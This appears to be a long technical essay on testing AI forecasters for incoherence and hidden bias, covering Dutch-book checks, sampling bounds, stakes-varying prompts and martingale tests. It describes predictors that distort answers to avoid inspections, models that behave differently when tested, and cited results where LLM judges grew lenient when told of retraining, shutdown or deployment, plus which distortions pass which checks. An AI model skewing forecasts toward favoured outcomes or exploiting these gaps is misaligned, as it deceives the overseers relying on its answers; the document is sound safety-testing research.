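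A coherence test needs some redundant questions, and the tester has to choose which ones are worth asking. Asking only for the probabilities of the 1,024 worlds would determine the whole table, but those answers would only have to sum to one. They also would not include P(H), the answer the plant's owner acts on.

### The cost of checking everything

Even after the model has answered the questions, deciding whether its answers are coherent can be hard. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time.

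Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into a list of answers. The puzzle is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. For every point, a predictor gives probability 1/3 to each of "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue". It gives probability 0 to any point having two colours and to any two connected points sharing one. Every world with positive probability must then be a legal colouring. Conversely, if a legal colouring exists, giving probability 1/3 to it and to each of the two versions that rotate its colours fits all the answers. The answers are therefore coherent exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Such puzzles are hard in general, so checking coherence is too, even when each question mentions at most two propositions.

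Georgakopoulos and colleagues also found that if m answers are coherent, some joint distribution over at most m + 1 possible worlds fits them, so a short list of worlds can prove coherence. A program can also look for a Dutch book without writing out every world. It can propose a set of bets, search for one world in which they lose money, and use that world to correct the bets. The search is itself a hard problem, but there are many practical methods for it.

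None of this is a problem with ten propositions, because a linear program with 1,024 worlds is small. With three hundred propositions, a tester can't expect any method to work in every case.

### Contradictions that small groups miss

Checking only a few answers at a time takes less computation, but it can miss inconsistencies, as the three pump faults showed. Another example shows how much it can miss. Three inspectors have each recorded whether they think the component is defective. The predictor gives each of them a 50% chance of having written "defective", and gives a 100% chance that any two of them disagree.

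Suppose a predictor is certain that each pair among three inspectors will disagree on a yes-or-no verdict. Its forecast for any one pair is coherent, because it could put 50% on each of the two ways they can disagree. But the three forecasts can't all be right, since at least two of the three verdicts must match. A bettor could sell the predictor a third of a ticket on each disagreement, where a full ticket pays 1 if that pair disagrees. The bettor would collect 1 and pay out at most 2/3, for a guaranteed profit of at least 1/3.

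The example adapts a parable by the mathematician Ernst Specker, in which a suitor opens two of three boxes and always finds one full and one empty. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) points out that such results are possible only if nobody can open all three boxes together. Like the suitor, a tester who never combines the answers about different pairs will not see that they contradict each other.

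The contradiction can be less obvious. If the predictor gave each of the three disagreements a probability of 0.70, every pair would still look reasonable. But at most two of the disagreements can happen, so their probabilities can sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.10. The arbitrage profit is 0.033, the same as for the plant's spot distortion.

Some contradictions appear only in larger groups of questions. Suppose nine inspectors sit in a ring and the predictor is certain that each disagrees with the next. Their verdicts would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible with an odd number of inspectors. Any eight of the nine answers are coherent, but a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of 0.11 by betting against all nine.

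These contradictions depend on a loop in the connections between propositions. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly check whether the answers are coherent when each question involves at most two propositions and the connections form no loop. A tester should therefore include questions that close loops. For example, a tester who has asked about the component together with the shutdown, and about the shutdown together with the loss of the main customer, should also ask about the component together with the loss of the customer.

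### A ladder of bettors

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, orders such checks by the maximum number of answers, k, that the bettor may combine. Each check computes the largest guaranteed profit within that limit. This profit never falls as k increases, and it equals the full arbitrage profit when the bettor may combine all the answers.

With all fourteen events about the distorted plant, the profit is 0.010 on rung 2, where it comes from H and "C and H", and 0.033 from rung 3 up. For the ring of inspectors, the profit is zero through rung 8 and 0.11 on rung 9.

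For any fixed group size k, the work grows polynomially with the number of answers. A hundred answers contain 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five, and each group needs a small linear program. The tester can skip most groups because their questions have no logical link. Dragonevskiy says the underlying mathematics is standard and claims as new only the correspondence between limited bettors and levels of checking.

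*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead limits the bettor's computing time. It starts from the fact that full coherence requires knowing every logical truth. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum, even without calculating it.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities for logical statements as prices in a market that stays open day after day. Its criterion is that no trader with a limited tolerance for losses can earn unlimited profit using a strategy computable in polynomial time. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this criterion, and the algorithm's probabilities become coherent in the limit. However, the paper describes the algorithm as "ultimately impractical", and a guarantee about the limit gives little information about a trained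 network's answers today.

Incoherent probabilities on linked questions are easier to interpret when any competent forecaster would recognise the link. Suppose H is equivalent to some statement about pipe stresses, but showing this takes a long engineering calculation. If the predictor gave the two different probabilities, the most likely explanation would be that it had not done the calculation.

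### Small panels and templates

If the subject is small enough, a tester can ask every question. Andrews and Sarkar did this with the fourteen events for one day's stock return. Such a panel exposes any contradiction among those events, and the tester doesn't have to guess which relation will fail.

The method soon requires too many questions, since two days of returns give 16 possible worlds and 65,534 events. Andrews and Sarkar instead merged the four ranges into two groups in six ways, such as up and down or extreme and central, and asked about the four joint events under each. They also asked about the 28 single-day events, for 52 questions in total. They found larger profits when joint events added up to another event in the set, so a tester who has to drop questions should keep every event in those sums.

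Templates, such as the negation and chain-rule checks, cover more subjects with fewer questions on each. Filbry and colleagues built theirs on existing forecasting questions, such as whether a Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes. Changing the threshold in such a question produces more linked questions, because a film can never be more likely to reach a higher score than a lower one.

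Improvement on one template is weak evidence of improvement on the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together, violations above 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases on the negation check, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the paraphrase check and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The more complex Bayes' rule check also still exposed many violations in the stronger model. Between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, large violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%, while large negation violations fell by almost four fifths.

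The subject of the questions matters as much as the template. Potash found that persistent incoherence was limited to certain items. Dragonevskiy's planned analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, pooled several templates and gave a median profit of 0.0001. A breakdown made afterwards, using negations and paraphrases, gave zero for questions about capital cities but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. A tester who reported only the pooled figure would have missed these differences between subjects.

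### Random sampling and the 3/n bound

Random sampling lets the tester put a number on how common violations are. Suppose a share p of all question sets would show a violation, and the tester draws n sets independently. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that an empty result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

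For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For example, Fluri and colleagues swapped the two players' positions on 400,000 chess boards, and the engine's evaluation never changed by more than 0.75. Larger changes could still occur in up to about one position in 133,000.

Suppose a predictor distorts one question in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of including a distorted question, a tester needs about 300,000 sets of linked questions, each starting from a randomly drawn question. At three questions per set, that is 900,000 queries. Existing audits are much smaller. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes one with 4,749 families of related questions, and an audit of that size would have about a 5% chance of including a distorted question.

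The calculation also assumes that sets without the distortion never fail. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the three or so sets with the distortion would be mixed in with 3,000 false alarms.

### Searching for violations

Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the chess positions where rotating or mirroring the board changes the engine's evaluation most, then alters and recombines them. The change exceeded 0.5 for 0.05% of random positions, and for 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% of positions in three runs of the search. Changes above 0.05 were less common in the search, at about 9% compared with 15% for random positions.

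Access to a model's internals can help more. In one test, a model judged whether legal cases involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact to which it gave the most weight reversed half of its "no violation" decisions, whereas rewording a random fact changed only decisions where its probability was already near 50%.

Searching for failures gives no bound on how often they occur. The search picks positions that look likely to fail, so the share of failures it finds is not the rate in ordinary use. If it finds no failures, the search may just have been poor.

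The search also picks out the largest cases of ordinary incoherence. With the random errors of 0.02 from the earlier example, the largest of 10,000 gaps between H and the sum of its parts would typically be about 0.14. That gap allows a profit of nearly 0.05, more than the spot distortion does. The tester should therefore repeat the worst sets in fresh sessions, where gaps caused by random errors will mostly disappear. To allow for errors that persist, the tester can run an equally long search on the reference predictors.

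### A learned adversary

A tester could also train a second network to find the violations. In the second part of his experiment E-A2, Dragonevskiy had a small network divide a budget among eight sets of bets against a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four sets relied on real logical relations and could guarantee a profit. The other four were decoys that paired a statement with the negation of an unrelated one, so no bet on them could guarantee a profit. The network's inputs were only the model's probabilities and surface features, such as whether a question contained a negation and how many words two questions shared, and did not identify which relations were real.

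At first, the network put about half its budget on the genuine sets, as expected by chance. After training, it put 75% there (70% to 79% across four runs). So a network can learn to recognise usable links from experience, which matters for checking ordinary text, where no template supplies the logic.

However, the task was narrow. The adversary chose among ready-made sets of questions rather than writing its own, and a quarter of its budget still went to decoys. Dragonevskiy has not tested the method on free text, no outside reviewer has examined the work, and only his own records show that he set the pass marks in advance. The experiment is a reason to try learned adversaries, but not yet to rely on them.

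### Questions near decisions

The other strategies don't take into account how people will use the answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Those would be the queries the Guardrail relies on. There could be thousands of them and they would still be a tiny share of all possible questions, so random sampling would probably miss them.

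Suppose one question in 1,000 can trigger an inspection, and a predictor distorts its answers to 1% of these questions and no others. The distortion then affects one question in 100,000, so a tester who samples from all questions needs 300,000 random sets to be reasonably sure of finding a distortion. If the tester samples only from questions that can trigger an inspection, 300 sets are enough.

If a predictor is biased against inspections, the most informative plants are those whose honest answer for H is just above the owner's inspection threshold of 0.15. Lowering an answer of 0.05 would not change the owner's decision, and bringing 0.60 below the threshold would take a very large distortion. Since the direct answer for H may be the distorted one, the tester should pick plants by the sum of the answers for "C and H" and "not-C and H" instead.

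Choosing questions near decisions works only for decisions the tester has thought of. If an insurer also used the forecasts and the tester had not considered this, the tester would not check for distortions that favored some outcome in the insurer's decisions. Some questions should therefore be chosen at random, and the sets near decisions need their own reference sets.

### Holding some sets back

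Developers who can see the test questions may train on them or keep whichever version of the network scores best. A good score then shows much less about how the network does on other questions.

Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini to remove contradictions between statements and their negations, using one Russian phrase for the negation. The remaining profit was 0.0000076 with that phrase and 0.0052 with a different Russian phrase not used in training. The second figure is almost 700 times the first, although still far below the 0.126 of a comparison model. A test that reused the training phrase would have made the model look much more coherent than it was.

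The tester should hold back whole templates, wordings and subjects, as well as new examples of familiar ones. The method for generating questions can be public as long as the held-back question sets are not. Once developers change the network in response to the result on a set, that set no longer counts as held back. Showing that violations affect fewer than one set in 1,000 takes 3,000 sets without a failure, so a tester who expects ten rounds of revision needs 30,000 sets that no developer has seen, or a way to generate new ones for each round.

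## Rewording the question and changing the stated stakes

A joint distribution assigns each proposition one probability, regardless of how the question is worded. A tester can therefore ask about the same proposition in several wordings, languages and answer formats, change the stated consequences of the answer, and expect the same probability every time. Dragonevskiy calls this requirement the law of one price, after the economic rule that identical goods should cost the same.

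Suppose a predictor gives C, "the component is defective", a probability of 0.20 when its answer will only be filed, but 0.10 when the plant's owner will pay for an inspection if the answer exceeds 0.15. A bettor can buy a ticket on C at 0.10 and sell one at 0.20, gaining 0.10 whether or not the component is defective. The profit per unit staked is 0.05, compared with 0.033 for the spot distortion.

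### Why the stakes matter most

A tilted model passes every check on answers given in one context, because all its answers come from one table. Suppose a predictor uses the honest table when nothing depends on its answers and the tilted table when an inspection depends on them. Each set of answers is coherent, but C has a probability of 0.20 in one and 0.156 in the other. A tester who compares the two contexts will find this difference.

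Changing the stated consequences of an answer tests for honesty directly, because the honest posterior doesn't depend on what the answers will cause. A predictor that favours some outcome has a reason to change its answer when that answer affects what happens. Rewording is less useful for this test, since such a predictor has no obvious reason to answer differently when the question is translated into Russian.

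The test cannot detect a bias that stays the same when the stated stakes change. A predictor that always answers from the tilted table passes because it gives C a probability of 0.156 in both contexts. A predictor also passes if it judges the stakes from the subject and understates the risk of shutdowns even when the prompt says that nobody will act on the answer. Some AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and behave differently, so a consistent answer to an obviously artificial stake is only weak evidence of honesty.

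### The matched design

The test is valid only if the part that varies carries no evidence about the proposition. This rules out H, "the plant shuts down within a year", in this example. If a high answer leads to an inspection, and inspections prevent shutdowns, an honest predictor should change its answer for H when it learns what the owner plans to do. C is safer, because nothing the owner does later can change whether the component is defective now. But an owner who plans an inspection may have noticed something wrong, so the plan could still be evidence about C. The tester can remove that evidence by saying that a coin toss decided which forecasts the owner would act on.

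To separate wording from stakes, the tester can combine every wording with every stated consequence, so four wordings and three consequences make 12 questions. Comparing the average answer for each consequence shows the effect of the stakes, and comparing the average for each wording shows the effect of the wording. The version without stakes also needs an added sentence, matched to the stakes sentence in length, tone and numbers, because any added sentence might change the answer.

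Repeating an identical question shows how much the answers vary without any rewording. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, under identical conditions, and 21.2% of its verdicts on individual prompts changed. The two models the judge was comparing were almost tied, which probably made the verdicts less stable than usual.

The same stakes can also have several wordings. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, wrote decisions in three forms that should lead to the same choice. For the plant, these would be:

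- inspect if the probability of a defect is above one third;
- missing a defect costs twice as much as a needless inspection;
- an inspection is a bet that gains 2 points if the component is defective and loses 1 if it is sound.

If missing a defect costs r times as much as a needless inspection, the threshold for inspecting is a defect probability of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of r from 2 to 19 on questions about kidney disease, a party game with hidden roles, and social science experiments. From each model's answers, they inferred one probability per case, and then how high that probability had to be before the model acted. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the form of the question and were often higher for bets. The strongest models showed little of this dependence.

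A tester who states the stakes only as a bet could mistake a model's reaction to betting for a reaction to the stakes. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes prompts that would help to avoid this by presenting the same case as a bookmaker's bet, a trading contract or a choice between a flat fee and payment by results, and asking for a probability each time.

### How much irrelevant changes move answers

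Andrews and Sarkar tested whether remarks from the person asking would affect GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts by inserting one of seven notes between the past returns and the question. The largest increases in arbitrage profit came from "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". Notes about having had coffee, a phone battery at 70%, fear of what the stock might do, and having 10% of one's savings in the company also produced statistically significant increases.

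These profits measure contradictions between answers given with the same note, not how far the note moved the answers. A note that moved all the answers to another coherent set would leave the profit at zero. A pull towards 0.70, however, does create contradictions. If the model moved every answer a tenth of the way there, answers of 0.20 for an event and 0.80 for its complement would become 0.25 and 0.79. Those two answers alone would allow a profit of 0.02, about ten times the model's usual figure. A tester looking for distortion should also record how far each answer moved from the one given without a note.

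The savings note comes closest of the seven to stating a stake, but it doesn't say that any decision depends on the forecast. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that the investor's optimism might be evidence, because the investor could know something. That would justify different answers, but not answers that contradict each other.

Dragonevskiy measured how probabilities shift between contexts by putting the same propositions to four small models as Russian yes-or-no questions and as English true-or-false questions. He read the probabilities from the first word of the answer. Betting against a model's two probabilities for a proposition yields a profit per unit staked of half the difference between them.

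| Model | Mean profit across formats | Propositions with profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The average difference was about 0.30 for the smallest model and 0.13 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's two answers differed by more than 0.50 on about one proposition in eight, but its planned overall measure was almost zero within a single format.

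Dragonevskiy made this comparison after seeing the results of the planned analysis, so it is exploratory. The language and answer format also changed together, so the figures can't show which mattered. On a new set of questions, the smallest model's profit was 0.099 before any further training, so the exact size of the profit also depends on the questions.

Some disagreements between formats were measurement errors. In one early run, a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers, so Dragonevskiy discarded the run. He also left a third format, with numbered options, out of the comparison because its answers barely correlated with those from the other two and flipped after an irrelevant preamble. He found these faults by comparing formats, after his check for unusable replies had missed them.

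### Context-sensitivity without a goal

Dragonevskiy also argues that even a network trained perfectly to predict text will be sensitive to context. Suppose half the training text about some kind of vibration comes from independent engineers, who always write that it signals a defect, and half comes from the manufacturer's staff, who always write that it doesn't. The engineers use a technical style 80% of the time and a plain style 20% of the time, and the staff do the reverse.

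A network that predicts the next word does best when its probabilities match how often each statement follows each style. By Bayes' rule, the writer of a technical text has an 80% chance of being an engineer. The ideal network therefore gives "this vibration signals a defect" a probability of 0.80 in a technical context and 0.20 in a plain one. Each answer is coherent on its own, because the probabilities of the claim and its opposite sum to 1 in both contexts. But a bettor who sells the claim at 0.80 in the technical context and buys it at 0.20 in the plain one makes 0.60, or 0.30 per unit staked.

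In general, let ρ measure how strongly style goes with authorship, so that each group uses its usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The two answers are then (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and buying one ticket at the lower price and selling one at the higher guarantees a profit of ρ, which is 0.6 in the example. More data or a bigger network wouldn't close the gap, because these answers are already the best possible for that training objective, which never compares a proposition's probability in one context with its probability in another. A tester therefore couldn't infer anything about the network's goals from the gap of 0.60.

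One objection is that context can be evidence, since style shows who is probably writing and a network that ignored it would predict the text less well. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that the requirement covers only contexts that the model's deployers have declared equivalent. A person who asks a question in plain style has chosen that style freely and is not a random author from the training text, so the choice is no evidence about the vibration.

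This reply works when the tester chooses the wording. It is weaker for ordinary users, whose wording can reflect what they know. For example, an engineer who sounds worried may have seen a crack. Dragonevskiy also notes that finding afterwards that his measurements fit the theorem is different from testing the theorem, and his four models could be inconsistent for other reasons, such as poor Russian.

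The Scientist AI's training data might avoid the problem, because Bengio and colleagues want claims attributed to their sources. A Predictor that matched its target posterior should then not imitate the engineers just because a question sounded technical. If a Predictor trained on this data still failed the wording test, the likely causes would be approximation error or a fault in how the preparatory stage rewrote the text.

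### Telling a model what its answer will cause

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a stakes test. Three language models judged whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. The instructions in the neutral condition didn't mention consequences. Each of the other three conditions added one warning, either that models with low scores would undergo retraining, that models with low safety scores would be permanently shut down, or that models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users.

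The largest shift on safety tests came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe in the neutral condition and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment. A keyword search of the model's written reasoning for 4,560 judgments under the three warnings found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the effect.

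Gupta and colleagues describe the leniency as consistent, but their detailed results are more mixed. They tested 36 combinations of judge, response type and warning on each of two safety benchmarks. The share of unsafe verdicts fell in 30 combinations and rose in 3 on HarmBench, but fell in 16 and rose in 13 on WildGuard. The neutral condition had no added sentence of comparable length and urgency, so the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" or the mention of a safety audit may have caused some of the shift.

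*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found no significant change in the models' stated confidence. A predictor should behave this way, since the penalty has no bearing on whether the answer is right. But the penalty applied to the model's own score, and a predictor's confidence might still change when the stated consequences fall on other people.

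The stated stakes could also change a model's stated probability even if the model has no goal. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later commit to an answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether they were right. If a stated probability partly expresses readiness to act, it could fall when acting would have worse consequences.

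There does not seem to be a published experiment in which researchers tell a forecaster what its probabilities will cause and then reverse that consequence. Gupta and colleagues' experiment shows why results are hard to interpret without the reversal. They expected the deployment warning to make judges stricter and called the leniency a paradox. But a lenient verdict helped the judged model in all three conditions, by sparing it retraining, sparing it shutdown, or getting it deployed. The judge may therefore have favoured the model it was judging, or it may become more lenient whenever the stakes sound high. A warning that high-scoring models would be shut down could have distinguished these explanations.

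### A favoured outcome or suggestibility

For the plant, the reversed rule could be an audit that inspects components with low answers to look for defects the forecasts missed. The table shows invented answers from five kinds of predictor for C, whose honest probability is 0.20.

| Predictor | Answer only filed | Inspection if above 0.15 | Inspection if below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
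| Always too low | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lowers answers whenever something depends on them | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Moves towards any number in the prompt | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Avoids inspections | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The third predictor also avoids the inspection under the first rule, so a tester who used only that rule could mistake it for the last predictor. Under the reversed rule, its answer moves in the wrong direction for avoiding an inspection.

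The fourth predictor, which is drawn to numbers in the question, is harder to rule out because its answers shift in the same directions as those of the predictor that avoids inspections. To tell them apart, the tester can set the threshold high enough that the honest answer, 0.20, already prevents an inspection, for example by saying that the owner inspects only above 0.30. The predictor that avoids inspections would then have no reason to move from 0.20, while the one drawn to numbers would still drift upwards. Mentioning 0.15 without attaching any consequence to it would also move only the predictor drawn to numbers.

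Asking about not-C in the same contexts adds another check. A predictor that gives higher numbers when the stakes sound serious will raise its answers for both C and not-C, while one that is avoiding an inspection and keeping its answers consistent will move them in opposite directions.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chances of success and of failure in 60 scenarios, such as passing an exam. Its optimism score is the success answer minus the chance of success implied by the failure answer, which equals the sum of the two answers minus 100. Fourteen models scored above zero, but the score can't distinguish optimism from a habit of giving high numbers. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 70%. Cho and Koshiyama therefore also report the average success and failure answers separately.

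The direction has to be relative to an outcome. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) scored texts relative to an institution's goal, such as getting more people to enrol. Models summarised the same six facts with and without instructions from the institution. They rarely left out unfavourable facts, but all 12 model configurations described the facts in terms more favourable to the goal when given the instructions. The prompt supplied the goal in this study, but someone testing a predictor has to guess which outcomes the predictor might favour.

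One component would not settle the matter, so the tester can write 20 propositions about different subjects, with a higher answer leading to an inspection for half of them and a lower answer for the other half. The tester records in advance which way each answer should move if the predictor is avoiding inspections. If the shifts were random and independent, 16 or more would match these predictions only 0.6% of the time. A predictor that always lowers its answers would match only about half. The match should also disappear when the same propositions affect only an unimportant decision, such as which colour to paint the pump house.

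## Testing what the predictor expects to believe later

An honest answer should not depend on the stakes. It should change with new evidence, but the average change expected in advance should be zero. If the plant's owner expects next month's inspection to raise the probability of a shutdown from 0.20 to 0.30 on average, the probability should already be 0.30 today.

A quantity is a *martingale* if today's value equals the expected value of tomorrow's. The expected-evidence check applies this property to C. An inspection will move the honest answer for H from 0.20 to either 0.60 or 0.10, and the average of those two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.20. In the test described here, the predictor gives its answers at different times.

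In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, the *reflection principle*. A person's probability for H today, conditional on their probability for H tomorrow being r, should be r. At the plant, tomorrow's answer will be 0.60 exactly when the inspector finds a defect, so conditioning on that answer is the same as conditioning on C. The probability of H given C is 0.60, as the principle requires. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale property.

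*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) describes the principle as one about learning and other favourable changes of opinion, so it doesn't apply when people expect their judgement to get worse. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of the critics' counterexamples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would cloud his mind and had no reason to adopt in advance the opinions he would hold while listening to them. The principle also doesn't apply when people expect to lose memories. Suppose someone who has seen the defect gives H a probability of 0.60, but knows that by next year they will have forgotten it and gone back to 0.20. They can predict a fall of 0.40, yet 0.60 is still the right probability now.

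A network that keeps no memory between queries loses access to any records removed from its context, so the later context in a test must contain everything in the earlier one plus the new evidence. The tester should also use the same trained network both times, since a retrained version could be better or worse.

### Forecast evidence and real evidence

An *internal* test uses evidence that the predictor itself forecasts. The tester asks for the probability that an inspection will find a defect, adds each possible finding to the records in a separate session, asks for the probability of H again, and averages the answers using the predictor's own probabilities as weights. An inspector's written report could take too many forms to list, so the tester can instead sample many reports from the model's own forecast and average the resulting answers. These answers have a standard deviation of 0.20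 in the honest table, so measuring their average to within 0.01 at two standard errors takes 1,600 reports.

Every coherent model passes the internal test, including the tilted one, because the average is the expected-evidence sum again.

An *external* test uses evidence that actually arrives. Inspectors open the component at many plants like this one, and the tester asks for the probability of H before the inspection and again after it, before any repairs. The inspectors find defects at the true rate of 0.20, not the tilted model's predicted 0.156, so the model's average answer after inspection is 0.20 × 0.429 + 0.80 × 0.053 = 0.128. The table shows both tests for the honest predictor and the three distorted ones.

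| Predictor | Answer for H | Internal average | Mean after real inspections | Mean once outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Spot distortion | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Tilted | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.128 | 0.200 |
| Mechanism-biased | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

The size of the drift after an inspection is

drift = (true rate of C − stated P(C)) × (stated P(H | C) − stated P(H | not-C)).

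For the tilted model, this is 0.044 × 0.376 = 0.017. The mechanism-biased model assigns the right probability to C, so the first factor is zero and its answers don't drift.

In this example the external test is no more sensitive than checking C directly. The answer for H after an inspection depends only on C, so both tests need about 325 inspections. The external test is more useful when the evidence is a month of sensor logs, maintenance notes and news, because the tester needs only two answers per plant and doesn't have to list the propositions in the evidence or ask for a forecast of each one.

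The choice of evidence matters too. Suppose an alarm sounds before 90% of shutdowns and also at 10% of plants that keep running. Once the tester knows whether the alarm has sounded, the tilted model's average answer rises from 0.111 to 0.148. The mechanism-biased model's average also rises, from 0.100 to 0.139, because the alarm is an early sign of the shutdown rather than a cause. A tester who can't wait for H should look for early signs like this one.

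### Internal tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, introduced the martingale test for language models. In their example, a drug trial has 100 patients, half of whom have finished. A model reads the first fifty results and generates the other fifty, and the company uses the whole set to decide whether to stop early. The patients are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information, so the model should give patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovery. If its average prediction changes as it reads results it generated itself, it is treating them as new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

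A model that predicts the next word has a joint distribution over texts, so its current probability for patient 100 automatically equals the average of its later probabilities for that patient. The model can still fail the test because the test compares two different patients.

Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, on three kinds of synthetic data: coin-like outcomes with rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, numbers from a bell curve, and short clinical records linking a symptom to a disease. They did not test every model on every kind of data. They checked two consequences of the martingale property. The average outcome should be the same at every future position, and later changes should be uncorrelated with the outcomes just before them. They compared each result with a 95% range from a standard Bayesian model run in the same way.

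Given 50 coin outcomes, most models stayed within the range when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100 more. On bell-curve data, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the clinical records.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) adapts the idea to transformers trained to choose between actions with uncertain rewards. It compares the probabilities of all the actions before and after the network generates its own future actions and rewards, and tests the changes jointly.

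In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. On a test of common sense, the settled probabilities gave the correct answer 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model was asked directly. Showing it five of its ordinary answers first brought accuracy back to 78%. The researchers also fine-tuned models to remove most of the drift, but warn that this stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct and does not remove deep-seated biases.

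He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's reasoning moves its opinion in a predictable direction. A second model read the reasoning and scored the opinion expressed at each step from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line:

change in opinion = M × starting opinion + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Honest reasoning gives a slope of zero on average. A positive slope means that reasoning entrenches the starting opinion. For example, if M = 0.10, an opinion that starts at 0.90 moves up by 0.08 more per step than one that starts at 0.10.

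M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt that had a single model reason step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on value-laden questions from an online debating forum. Independent errors in scoring the starting opinion would push M below zero, so they can't explain the positive values. On forecasting questions, combinations with M further from zero had worse Brier scores. He and colleagues found no such link for decisions about whether to accept academic papers. They leave the effect of outside evidence to future work.

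The Martingale Score detects tilted models poorly because it uses the slope and ignores the constant. Suppose a model halves the odds of a shutdown at many plants, and its answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the outcomes arrive, its answers rise by 0.11 on average, but the slope is −0.05. Judged by the score alone, the model would seem to revise its answers slightly too readily. The tester should report the average change as well as the slope.

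### Movement and uncertainty

A predictor's answers can also change too much or too little without drifting in either direction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) measures this by comparing two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in an answer over time. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p) for an answer p, which is 0.25 at p = 0.50 and zero at p = 0 or 1. The paper proves that for an honest reasoner, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

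The proof takes one line of algebra. If an answer goes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

By the martingale property, the expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

In the honest table, a finding of "defective" moves the answer by 0.40 and "sound" moves it by 0.10. Expected movement, the average squared change, is 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.04. Uncertainty also falls by 0.04, from 0.16 to an average of 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.09 = 0.12. With real inspections, the tilted model's expected movement is 0.023 but its uncertainty falls by only 0.010, so its expected movement is more than twice what it should be.

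The tester could rely on this ratio at this plant, but not in general. By the formula, the excess movement is the drift multiplied by 1 − 2p, so an upward drift produces too much movement when the answer is below 0.50 and too little when it is above. These effects cancel across a mixture of plants. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working paper simulates a reasoner that handles evidence correctly but starts at 0.60 when the right probability is 0.50. A simple test for average drift rejected this reasoner 11%, 20% and 52% of the time, given 10, 30 and 100 sequences of answers. The movement test rejected it 5% or 6% of the time, about its false-alarm rate. When the reasoner instead overreacted to evidence, the movement test rejected it 62% of the time with 100 sequences, compared with 3% for the drift test.

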